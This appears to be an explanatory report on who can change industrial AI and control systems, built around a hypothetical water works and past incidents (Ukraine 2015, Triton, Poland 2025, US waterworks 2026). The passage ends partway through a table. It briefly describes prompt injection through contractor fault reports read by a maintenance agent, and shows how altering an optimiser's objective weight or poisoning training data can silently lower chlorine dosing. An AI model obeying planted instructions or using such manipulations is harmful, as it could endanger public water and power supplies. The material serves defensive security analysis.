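# Who may change industrial AI and critical infrastructure: identity security for control systems and autonomous operations

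## Control systems, the AI connected to them, and what an identity is

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes and equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks, the breakers in a substation and the valves in a refinery. Unlike office computing (IT), OT produces physical changes. A valve opens when it receives a command from an account with the right permissions, whether the person using the account is an employee or a thief. Identity security is the part of computer security that covers who or what holds each account, how a system checks the holder, and which commands the account may give. It now also has to cover AI software, which holds some of the accounts and chooses some of the commands.

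### How a control system fits together

The running example from here on is a hypothetical water works that treats 10,000 cubic metres of river water a day. Chlorine kills the germs that filtration leaves behind. The works normally adds 0.95 milligrams per litre (mg/L), or about 9.5 kg a day. An optimiser (AI or other software that chooses settings to meet a goal within stated limits) picks the dose, which must stay between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. The treated water then passes through a storage tank that holds four hours' supply, roughly 1,670 cubic metres.

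A flow meter, which is a sensor, reads 417 cubic metres of water an hour. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment, multiplies the flow by the dose of 0.95 grams per cubic metre and runs the dosing pump at 396 grams of chlorine an hour. If the flow rises to 500 cubic metres an hour, the controller speeds the pump up to 475 grams an hour. The dose is the controller's setpoint, the value it has to hold. If someone changes the setpoint to 2.0 when the flow is 417 cubic metres an hour, the controller adds 20 kg of chlorine a day, even though it is working correctly.

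Operators follow all this on a screen, the human-machine interface (HMI), where they can also enter a new setpoint. A supervisory system gathers readings from the site's controllers, raises alarms and sends them commands. Engineers call this system SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) where the equipment is spread over long distances, and usually a distributed control system (DCS) in a single large plant. A database called a historian stores the readings. The safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors and controllers that shuts a process down when it nears danger, for instance by stopping the chlorine supply after a gas leak.

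Engineers usually sort this equipment into the Purdue levels, which run from field devices at the bottom to business networks at the top. The table shows the AI uses at each level listed in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

| Purdue level | At the water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
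|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow meter, chlorine analyser, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Dosing controller | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Operator screen, SCADA | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historian, optimiser | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
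| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, purchasing | AI agents and language models for office workflows, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Networks in real plants are less neatly separated. The security company Forescout found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated and that OT devices often shared a segment with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). When an office laptop and a controller share a segment, the layers offer little protection, and security depends more on which accounts can command the controller.

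### Why a breach can injure people, and why the plant has to keep running

Too little chlorine lets germs reach the taps, and far too much can make people ill. Other OT systems control dams or direct road traffic. Because these systems can physically harm people, CISA reserves "safety" for physical harm and uses "security" for the protection of information and information systems. An intruder who breaches security can go on to cause physical harm.

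Such cases are a minority, though a growing one. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, surveys industrial sites each year. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 34% of organisations had at least one cyber incident in the past year, up from 22%, and that the share of respondents who said an incident affected safety rose from 8% to 13%. These figures are self-reported, and an incident that "affected safety" did not necessarily hurt anyone.

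Far more often the harm is a stoppage. In the survey, 72% of respondents said incidents led to downtime, and the longest shutdown lasted a year. Office security tends to put secrecy first, but for a control system, staying in operation usually matters more. At the water works, an outsider who learns today's chlorine dose gains almost nothing, while if treatment stops, the tank runs dry in four hours at average demand. Secrecy still matters because network diagrams and control logic help an attacker plan, although a leaked diagram does its damage later, if at all. Reported theft of intellectual property rose from 6% to 31% in the same survey.

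Manual operation is the usual fallback, and it is weaker than managers tend to think. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that all the industrial security chiefs surveyed by SANS expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, and 62% of them counted on manual controls to get by for a while. Among the 696 practitioners in the main survey, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The sample of chiefs was smaller, so the contrast is only suggestive.

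Security measures can themselves interrupt operations. Standard IT tools find devices by sending them test traffic, and Dragos, an industrial security vendor, warns in its blog post *SANS State of OT Security 2025* that this scanning can disrupt industrial processes. Al Lindseth, a consultant quoted in SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, defines the aim in OT as "reducing exposure without interrupting production". The same constraint applies to accounts. Locking a user out after five wrong passwords is sensible for email, but in a control room during a flood it could keep the only person on duty from operating the pumps.

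### Four roles for AI

How much an AI system can affect a plant depends on where its output goes: to a person's screen, to a controller's setpoint, directly to the equipment, or into the programs and maintenance work that influence how the plant runs later. Companies have used AI in all four ways.

The mildest case is AI that only advises operators. On 11 November 2025, Honeywell (2025) announced a pilot at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where its software monitors a delayed coking unit, which breaks the heaviest oil into lighter products and solid coke. The software forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, and left the response to the operators. These results are preliminary and come from the seller, which gave no count of false warnings. One would want that count before relying on the tool.

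K-water, South Korea's public water company, lets AI choose setpoints. Its operators used to test the incoming water in a laboratory, consult a reference table and adjust the chemicals by hand, which took more than half an hour when the water suddenly changed. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a set of company slides from October 2025, describes the system that replaced this process. For coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump and settle, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types by measures such as turbidity and temperature, predicts the dose with models trained on past operating data, and sends the result to the dosing equipment. It repeats the analysis every one to five minutes, and a similar process sets the chlorine rate. People play a minimal part in the calculated rates, according to notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on K-water's Hwaseong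 plant. At 260,000 cubic metres a day, that plant is 26 times the size of the example works. K-water's system also sets valve openings and mixer speeds, so it is already close to direct control.

In direct control, the model adjusts the process without a conventional controller in between. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese automation company, reported on 29 October 2025 that its AI was running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the AI in a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. After checking the results there, it introduced the software in three phases, tied into the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. Yokogawa reported initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the unwanted gases) and about 5% in power, with a detailed evaluation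 still under way. It calls these programs "AI agents", but they are learned control rules for one process and have little in common with the agents in the next example.

From here on, "AI agent" means software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools. In April 2026, Siemens launched the Eigen Engineering Agent, which works inside the company's engineering platform, where it writes controller code, lays out operator screens and configures devices. It breaks a task into steps, checks its output against the project's requirements, revises it, and hands the work to an engineer for review. More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot. An agent like this can affect how a pump runs without ever sending it a command, because once someone loads the agent's code into a controller, that code will send commands for years. Maintenance agents are harder to document.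 The maintenance uses in CISA's list mostly forecast what will need repair, so they advise rather than act.

Nobody seems to have counted deployments by role, so each role's share has to be pieced together. Forecasting and advice are clearly the most widespread. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) found that power utilities use AI mainly to predict demand and rank maintenance jobs, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. In drinking water, pipe assessment and leak detection appears to have been the application researchers had described most often by 2022, according to *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*.

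AI that chooses setpoints is well established at a few operators and absent at many others. Shin's slides list 43 K-water plants as established, although Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* describes the expansion to 40-odd sites as still in progress. Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System* reported that the Korean city of Daejeon planned to have AI coagulant dosing in full operation at one plant from May 2025. Busan Metropolitan City expects to finish its own AI infrastructure only in 2029. Direct control by a learned model looks rare and limited to single units at single plants. Engineering agents are new, and we can't tell from the number of companies in a pilot how much agent-written code now runs in live controllers.

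*Scaling AI In Industrial Automation* (Rudnitzki, 2026), written on behalf of the software vendor Parsec, reports that about 72% of manufacturers deploy AI and 10% scale it effectively. These figures don't show how many use AI in control systems, because "deploy" may cover anything from a chatbot in the sales office to a controller on the production line. CISA's distinction by technique is more useful here. Predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

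### What an identity is

Staff and software both reach the plant through an identity, the record a system uses to recognise a person, program, device or AI agent and assign it permissions. Suppose the shift operator at the water works wants to raise the dose to 1.1 mg/L. She first types a password, which the system compares with her record. This step is authentication, checking that whoever makes a request has the identity they claim. The password is a credential, meaning anything used to prove an identity, such as a cryptographic key, a certificate or a digital token. The system then looks up whether a shift operator may change the dose. This second step is authorisation, deciding whether an identity is allowed to take the requested action.

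A thief who has her password passes the first check and can then do everything the second one allows her to do, without any software malfunctioning. Muncaster noted that the most frequently cited types of incident in the SANS survey were ransomware and the compromise of credentials and identities shared between IT and OT, at 31% each.

Programs need identities too. A service account is one used by a program rather than a person. The optimiser logs in through such an account with nobody present to type a password or answer a phone prompt, so its credential has to be stored where the program can reach it, and a thief may be able to reach it too. A privileged account is one that can change the safety or integrity of the plant or of its access rules. Whether an account is privileged depends on what it can do, so its holder may be a program, an outside contractor or a chief engineer.

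The water works has eight identities.

| Identity | Who or what uses it | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | The person on duty in the control room | Watches the process and responds to alarms |
| Process engineer | A member of staff | Looks after water quality and the optimiser's dose range |
| Controls engineer | A member of staff | Maintains the controllers' programs |
| Vendor support | The suppliers' technicians, from outside | Diagnoses and repairs purchased systems |
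| Optimiser service account | The optimiser | Sends the chlorine setpoint |
| Maintenance agent | An AI agent | Investigates faults and prepares maintenance work |
| Sensor-data service account | A data-transfer program | Carries readings to the historian and the optimiser |
| Identity administrator | A member of staff | Creates accounts, assigns permissions and withdraws them |

Three of the eight identities belong to software. Vendor support is on the list because a plant of this size is unlikely to write its own AI. Even K-water outsourced much of the work. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background* records that 16 small and medium-sized firms took part at Hwaseong, two of them on autonomous operation and six on energy management. The identity administrator has no control over the chlorine, but the account is privileged because whoever controls it can give any of the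 other seven identities new permissions or create a ninth.

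## What can be changed in an AI-driven plant, and by whom

In a plant without AI, five main things determine what the equipment does: setpoints, alarm limits, control logic, firmware and safety logic. Alarm limits determine when the operator gets a warning, so someone who moves a limit can hide a problem without changing the process. Control logic is the program inside a controller, here the rule that multiplies flow by dose. Firmware is the built-in software that runs this program. Safety logic determines when the safety instrumented system shuts the process down.

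AI adds eight more things that can be changed. The optimiser runs one version of a model, which its developers trained on past plant data, and calculates each dose from live sensor readings. Its objective is the formula that scores the possible doses, and its operating limits are the range it must stay within. An AI agent also has instructions, which describe its job, and tool permissions, which define the actions it can take. The last is the switch between advice and automatic control, which sends the optimiser's dose either to the operator's screen or straight to the controller.

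The table shows the usual pattern. Management of change is the formal review and sign-off that industrial sites require before anyone changes equipment or logic. The last column is inferred from what these reviews normally examine, and some sites will differ.

| What can change | Who usually holds it | How fast it acts | Would management of change notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint | Shift operator, optimiser | Seconds to minutes | No, this is routine operation |
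| Alarm limit | Shift operator, process engineer | At the next abnormal reading | Often |
| Control logic | Controls engineer | Once the controller runs it | Yes |
| Firmware | Controls engineer, vendor | After a restart | Yes |
| Safety logic | A few specialist engineers | At the next dangerous condition | Yes, with the strictest review |
| Model version | Vendor | At the next calculation | Only if the site counts an update as a change |
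| Training data | Historian's administrators, vendor | After the next retraining, perhaps months later | Rarely |
| Live sensor feed | Sensor-data service account, maintenance staff | At the next calculation | A new instrument, yes; altered values, no |
| Objective | Process engineer, vendor | At the next calculation | Rarely, if it is a number on a settings page |
| Operating limits | Process engineer | At the next calculation | Often |
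| Agent's instructions | Whoever configures the agent | At its next task | Rarely |
| Agent's tool permissions | Identity administrator, vendor | At its next action | Only if reviews cover access rules |
| Switch from advice to automatic control | Shift operator, process engineer | Immediately | The first time, yes; later, often not |

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes a thorough review, in which a board examines the engineering behind a proposed change, its effect on safety, its physical demands on the equipment, the disruption to production and the later maintenance burden. Management then authorises the change, and staff back up the system immediately before and after making it. This process works well for changes that somebody proposes, such as a new controller program, but badly for distorted sensor readings or a skewed batch of training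 data, which nobody submits for review.

Speed is another obstacle. Where AI only advises, CISA suggests feeding its recommendations into the existing change process, but this is impractical when an optimiser writes setpoints itself. K-water's software produces 288 to 1,440 results a day, too many for a review board to examine individually, so a review has to cover the model, data, objective and limits that produce them.

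Some developers of AI agents already keep these items apart. *OperAItor* (2026) describes an agent for simulated chemical processes that can issue up to three commands at a time, such as starting a standby pump or adjusting a target. The agent can't retune the controllers, change protection thresholds or bypass the safety system. The agent in *Narrow and Deep* (2026) works on a real air-handling plant, where software checks each command against a list of permitted data points, an allowed range, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits on change, and a waiting time. Somebody has to maintain these settings, and anyone who can edit them can widen what the agent may do.

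Changing one setting can be enough to move an AI assistant from giving advice to controlling equipment. In *IndustriConnect* (2026), a set of adapters that connect AI assistants to industrial equipment, a yes/no configuration setting lets the assistant write to the equipment. Every request then runs with the same privileges, whoever made it, and the adapters keep no tamper-evident log.

### The access matrix

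The access matrix is the standard way to record who may do what. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) described it for computers shared by many users and programs. Each row is an identity, each column is an object, and each cell holds the identity's rights over the object. A plausible matrix for the water works follows, with R for read and W for write.

| Identity | Dose setpoint | Controller program | Dose range and objective | Model version | Sensor readings | Sensor scaling | Permissions |
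|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift operator | RW | – | R | – | R | – | – |
| Process engineer | R | – | RW | R | R | R | – |
| Controls engineer | RW | RW | R | – | R | R | – |
| Vendor support | R | – | R | RW | R | R | – |
| Optimiser service account | RW | – | R | R | R | – | – |
| Maintenance agent | R | R | R | R | R | RW | – |
| Sensor-data service account | – | – | – | – | RW | R | – |
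| Identity administrator | – | – | – | – | – | – | RW |

The shift operator, the controls engineer and the optimiser account can write the dose. The other five identities can all change it by other means, which an auditor who reads only that column will miss.

One problem is that people can change the matrix. In Lampson's version, an identity with "owner" access to an object could give any other identity any right to it. The identity administrator at the water works has this kind of power.

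Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, made this precise by asking whether a particular identity can ever acquire a particular right, given a starting matrix and the commands that can alter it. They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every possible system. It can still be answered for some systems, and the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that other researchers presented one in the same year, for which the time needed to find the answer grows in proportion to the system's size.

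Even a complete answer would leave a further problem unsolved, because an account can change the dose without having the right to write it. If the sensor-data account delivers a different reading, the optimiser, which is authorised to write the dose, writes a different one. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction between having permission for an action and having the power to bring it about. Here, direct authority means the power to issue a command, and indirect authority means the power to change something that determines the command.

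### Drawing authority as a graph

A graph can show both kinds of authority. Each identity is a dot, as is the dosing controller, and an arrow runs from A to B wherever A can change something that determines what B does, whether that is a setting, a program, a reading or a permission. Following the arrows backwards from the controller until no new identity appears finds every identity with either kind of authority over it.

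Three arrows lead into the controller, from the shift operator, the controls engineer and the optimiser account. Four identities are one step further back. The process engineer sets the optimiser's limits and objective, vendor support updates its model, the sensor-data account supplies its readings, and the identity administrator can grant permission to write the dose. The maintenance agent is two steps back. It can edit the scaling that the data-transfer program uses to convert raw sensor signals into milligrams per litre, and the optimiser acts on the converted readings. All eight identities can therefore affect the dose, although the dose column of the matrix showed only three.

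Defenders of office networks have used such graphs for over a decade. *Chemins de contrôle en environnement Active Directory* (Bouillot and Gras, 2014) applied them to Active Directory, the Microsoft system many companies use to manage accounts and computers. It collected every relation that gives one object control over another, including permissions, group memberships and policy files, and chained these into "control paths" to measure how much power an account really has. Robbins (2017) sums up the question as "Who can become Domain Admin?" in *BloodHound 1.3*, a post about an analysis tool inspired by the French work. At a water works, the equivalent question is who can change the dose. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, advises organisations to find control paths with automated tools and to repeat the analysis whenever the perimeter of their most trusted systems changes.

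The count of eight out of eight is alarming but crude, because the graph doesn't show how far each identity can move the dose. While the operating limits hold, false readings can move the dose only between 0.5 and 2.0 mg/L. The process engineer can change those limits. The controls engineer can replace the program that multiplies flow by dose, and then the pump's capacity may be the only limit left. A more useful graph would label each arrow with the range of doses it allows and how long it takes to have an effect.

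It also helps to separate arrows that represent permissions from arrows that represent data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends two graphs for AI agents, one of delegated authority and one of where information came from and where it can flow. The identity administrator can remove a permission that nobody needs, but the optimiser can't work without readings, so that arrow has to stay and somebody has to check the data it carries. The second graph can also include people who have no account, so the count of eight is a minimum. For example, if the maintenance agent reads fault reports from outside contractors, a contractor could hide instructions in a report for the agent to follow (a technique called prompt injection).

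Plain arrows also can't represent joint decisions. If a model update needs approval from both the vendor and the process engineer, the graph still shows the vendor reaching the dose alone. The opposite mistake is to count two approvers as independent when one administrator can reset both their passwords. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, therefore look for the smallest groups of independently controlled parties that can cause an action. In their analysis of their company's own protocol, the normal route needed five such parties. Analysing only that route would have missed another, starting with the replacement of a certificate, that needed three.

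### How a changed objective alters the dose

The objective is the least familiar item in the table, and a small calculation shows how much depends on it. The optimiser at the water works chooses the dose d that makes the following score as low as possible:

J(d) = c·d + w·(r* − (d − D))²

The first term is the cost of the chlorine, where c is the cost per unit of dose. D is the chlorine that dirt and germs use up, so d − D is the residual, the chlorine left to protect the water in the pipes. The second term is a penalty for missing the target residual, r*, and the weight w sets how heavily a miss counts relative to the cost of the chlorine.

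The score is lowest where its slope, c − 2w(r* + D − d), equals zero, which gives d = r* + D − c/(2w). With D and r* both at 0.5 mg/L, the best dose is 1.0 − c/(2w). With c = 1 and w = 10, it is 0.95 mg/L, the works' normal dose. The residual is then 0.45 mg/L, slightly below target, because adding the last 0.05 mg/L would raise the score's dose term by more than it would reduce the penalty.

If somebody cuts w from 10 to 1, the best dose falls to 0.50 mg/L and chlorine use drops from 9.5 kg to 5 kg a day. The reaction with dirt and germs uses up the whole dose, leaving no residual. A check on individual commands would reject nothing, because the optimiser has minimised its score correctly, the controller has held its setpoint, and 0.50 lies within the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L.

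Other changes lead to the same dose. Only the ratio of c to w matters, so raising the cost figure from 1 to 10 has the same effect as cutting the weight from 10 to 1. Lowering the target residual to 0.05 also produces a dose of 0.50, as does a false reading of 0.05 for D. The process engineer, the vendor and the sensor-data account can therefore all cause the same failure, and no one could tell from the logged doses alone which of them was responsible.

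Published chlorine controllers have more complicated objectives, though the trade-off is similar. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) balances infection risk, breaches of the chlorine bounds, the amount of chlorine used, evenness across the network and smoothness over time. Several controllers surveyed in *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (2024) minimise the chlorine injected while keeping the residual within set levels. Because these controllers treat the residual as a limit, their objective has no weight on it that someone could reduce.

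### Evidence from altered objectives and data

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between a weight and a limit in simulated buildings. It compares designs rather than studying attacks, but the experiment is close to the chlorine example. Every five minutes, a controller sets heating, ventilation and cooling by predicting the result of each possible action and choosing the best. One version had to keep every room within its comfort range whenever possible. The other added a weighted penalty for discomfort to the cost of energy and carbon. Both used the same model and solver. They were tested on 30 training scenarios (six buildings in five climates, for 30 days each) and on 48 buildings not used to choose the weight, with lower scores being better.

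| Treatment of comfort | Comfort loss, 30 scenarios | Energy and carbon, 30 scenarios | Comfort loss, 48 new buildings | Energy and carbon, 48 new buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Weight of 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Weight of 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Weight of 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

In the 30 scenarios, cutting the weight from 10,000 to 3,000 multiplied the comfort loss by about six but lowered energy and carbon by only 3%. A manager who watched only the energy bill would have seen a slight improvement. Cutting the weight by a factor of ten, as at the water works, multiplied the comfort loss by more than 800.

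The damage was so abrupt because the building controller's penalty grows in direct proportion to the miss. In the chlorine formula, the penalty grows with the square of the miss, so every cut in w lowers the dose a little. With a proportional penalty, a cut changes nothing until the weight falls below the marginal cost of meeting the requirement, which economists call its shadow price. The controller then gives up comfort wherever the shadow price exceeds the weight. The shadow price varies with the building and the climate. At a weight of 3,000, the controller did moderate harm in the training scenarios but abandoned comfort in almost every new building, so a test at one site can't establish that a weight is safe at another.

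Weighted objectives are common in AI control. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a factory energy controller trained on a weighted sum of monetary and other costs. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review, notes that such penalties give no hard guarantee that each decision is safe.

If a hard limit replaces a weight in the objective, an attacker can no longer target the weight, but the limit then needs protection. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a cooling system, tested live in two commercial buildings, whose only objective is to use less energy. Separate constraints cover every other requirement, so if someone loosened them, the software would pursue only energy savings. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (Bakker, Bhattacharya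 and colleagues, 2018) models an attacker with a fixed budget for altering the numbers in an optimising controller's objective or constraints. Altering the constraints could do more harm. Giving the controller a false picture of the real system could be enough, without changing the system itself.

Someone who alters training data can sabotage a controller before it is built. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers engineers who record how a machine behaves and later use the stored data to design a controller. An attacker who could edit that data could make the finished controller destabilise the machine, even without knowing the engineers' design method. The false records were hard to detect because they still looked like a possible run of the machine. Little research covers this kind of attack. Most studies of attacks on machine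 learning in industrial control concern inputs that fool a finished model, according to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026).

*Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation* (2020) found that falsifying the live readings from a single sensor in a simulated chemical plant could force a shutdown in 31 to 39 minutes. Falsifying the readings from other sensors left the plant running, but at a much higher cost.

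The experiments with altered weights, records and readings all took place in simulation, and the record from real water works is more reassuring. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) examined 30 documented incidents and found that none had contaminated the supply, largely because operators could switch to manual control. But operators have to notice a problem before they switch. At the water works, a weight of 1 would bring the residual to zero and should set off a low-chlorine alarm, unless someone had changed the alarm limit. A weight of 5 would give a dose of 0.90 mg/L and a residual of 0.40, which an operator could easily mistake for normal operation.

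## What past incidents show about stolen, shared and misused accounts

The best-documented attacks on industrial sites relied on existing access, through an employee's login, an administrator's password or a manufacturer's default password that nobody had changed. Investigators have published enough detail on three of these attacks to trace which access the intruders used, what it let them do, what happened to the equipment and why the harm went no further.

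### Ukraine, 2015: a blackout through operators' logins

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut. The intruders opened breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources by the US government's Idaho National Laboratory.

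The intruders in the Ukrainian power grid attack seem to have logged in as staff. The power companies believed that somebody had acquired legitimate credentials beforehand, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Fraudulent emails had probably let the intruders into the office networks, perhaps as early as May 2014. From there they entered the control networks over a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection meant for remote users. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), reports that the VPNs appeared to lack two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

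These logins gave the intruders the same authority as a control-room operator. At two of the companies, staff watched the cursors on their own screens move and open the breakers. At the third, the intruders sent commands from their own computer. In all three cases, they opened the breakers by using the control software in the ordinary way. Early press coverage blamed two malicious programs found on the companies' machines, but E-ISAC and SANS concluded that neither could have caused the outage. The programs helped the intruders get in or slowed the repairs.

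The intruders also disabled the devices that carry commands to the substations, so nobody could close the breakers remotely. Engineers drove out and closed them by hand, and power was back within six hours. More than two months later, the companies were still running those substations manually. E-ISAC and SANS rate the event as minor for the national grid but probably critical for the companies. Few practitioners in the SANS survey were confident that their own plants could be run manually in a similar way.

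CISA's account is based on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations, and the US team could not examine the technical evidence itself. How the attack was carried out is well supported, because several groups of employees independently gave the same description. The companies believe the attackers used stolen credentials, and outside observers inferred that logins did not require a second authentication factor.

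### Triton, 2017: authority over the safety controllers

Triton is malicious software written for one model of safety controller, the Schneider Electric Triconex. In 2017 intruders installed it at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia. The US government attributes it to a Russian state research institute.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) traces how the intruders gained access. A badly configured firewall let them into the office network by May 2017. Around 29 May, they used a stolen administrator login to reach an engineering workstation in the distributed control system, which ran the refinery's normal operations. They also reached the workstation engineers used to program the safety controllers. The controllers accepted commands from that workstation without authentication, so anyone who controlled it could command them.

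A physical key switch on each controller could have blocked new programs, but the controllers were in the mode that accepts them. Operators saw alarms about the mode and dismissed them because site procedure required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day.

The malware was designed to give its users complete remote control of the safety system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). An intruder with that control could shut the plant down for no reason or prevent it from shutting down in an emergency. Preventing a shutdown is dangerous only when something else goes wrong, but these intruders had also broken into the system that could cause such a failure.

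The intrusion shut the refinery down twice but caused no physical damage. On 2 June, one safety controller detected a fault and the refinery stopped for a week. Engineers blamed a mechanical failure and restarted the plant, which gave the intruders two more months of access. On 4 August, six controllers tripped and the refinery stopped for ten days.

The controllers have redundant processors and compare the programs running on them. When the comparison failed in August, the controllers shut the process down, as designed. But the FBI traces the failure to bugs in the malware, and Mandiant, the security company that investigated, believed with moderate confidence that the attacker had stopped the plant by accident while still developing the means to cause physical damage (quoted in The Washington Times (2017)). A more careful programmer might not have triggered the check. After the shutdown,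 the intruders got back into a file server and collected information on how the facility had responded.

### Poland, 2025: default passwords and a forgotten route

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, intruders attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported on most of these attacks in January 2026. It published its findings on the smaller heat and power plant in August, after an investigation that took more than three months and that CERT Polska (2026) describes as considerably more complex than expected.

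Each farm had one device that served as both firewall and VPN and accepted logins from the internet without a second factor. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* explains that companies in the sector often reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen account might have opened many farms. Nobody knows whether this happened. The intruders had administrator rights on the devices and wiped them. Some of the devices had previously had serious software flaws, and if the intruders got those rights through a flaw, a second factor on user logins would not have stopped them.

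The equipment behind the firewall was easier to take over. Many of the controllers that report to the grid company and relay its commands still had default passwords, and the default accounts had permission to replace the firmware or delete system files. The intruders used these accounts to wreck the controllers. The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the intruders had enough access to disrupt generation too, but that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

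Changing the default password protected some of the operator screens at these farms. The intruders logged in and destroyed the data on screens whose administrator account still had the default password from installation. They tried to break the passwords that had been changed, but failed and left those machines undamaged. CERT Polska doesn't say how many screens were in each group.

At the larger heat plant, which serves nearly half a million customers, the intruders again came in through VPN accounts with no second factor. For some of these accounts, the VPN device had also stored the password for the next machine, so one login gave access to both. After months inside, the intruders had privileged accounts on the company's Windows network and used them to distribute data-destroying software. Security software detected the tampering through decoy files and stopped the destruction on more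 than 100 machines.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, did suffer a physical effect. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the intruders started from a wind farm whose cellular router was connected to a private mobile network that the grid company ran for its equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at the heat plant that had its default administrator password. Through that controller, the intruders reached the plant's control network, where they stopped several controllers and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and the treatment of process water shut down, interrupting the combined production of heat and power.

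Customers kept their heat and electricity because operators reacted quickly. They began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders, who left at around 10:10, were still in the network. Resetting the controllers shortened the outage but erased their logs. Maintenance was under way at the plant, and staff at first assumed that a contractor's engineer had made a mistake, so they reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska treated it as a possible attack because it already knew about the other attacks.

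The controller with the default password was there to communicate with the grid company, and hardly anyone would have thought of it as a way in. The example water works could have the same gap. If a supplier had once fitted a modem to the dosing controller, the modem would not be on the list of eight identities, and anyone who reached it could stop the pump.

### The 2026 attacks on American waterworks, and four shorter cases

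Cybersecurity Dive reported that intruders attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, and that the wave of attacks affected utilities in at least 12 states. CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems that intruders had targeted during July, including failed attempts, most commonly through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026)). Operators, vendors or integrators had installed the modems, which CISA warned may not appear in a utility's documentation or routine scans.

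According to the CISA alert quoted in Security Affairs' *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, the intruders changed controllers' network addresses and passwords, which can lock out operators. Utilities told the FBI about flooding and lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) records that at least one organisation found altered controller programs at several sites. Clayton County, Georgia, told residents to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. In New Jersey, staff switched to manual operation and the supply continued. Investigators suspect groups linked to Iran, though Minnesota officials could not say whether a single group was responsible.

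Four shorter cases follow the same outline.

| Case | Identity or access used | Authority it carried | Physical result | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, Australia, 2000 | A former contractor's control software and radio equipment | Commands to sewage pumping stations | About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and waterways | Very little, until police found the equipment in his car |
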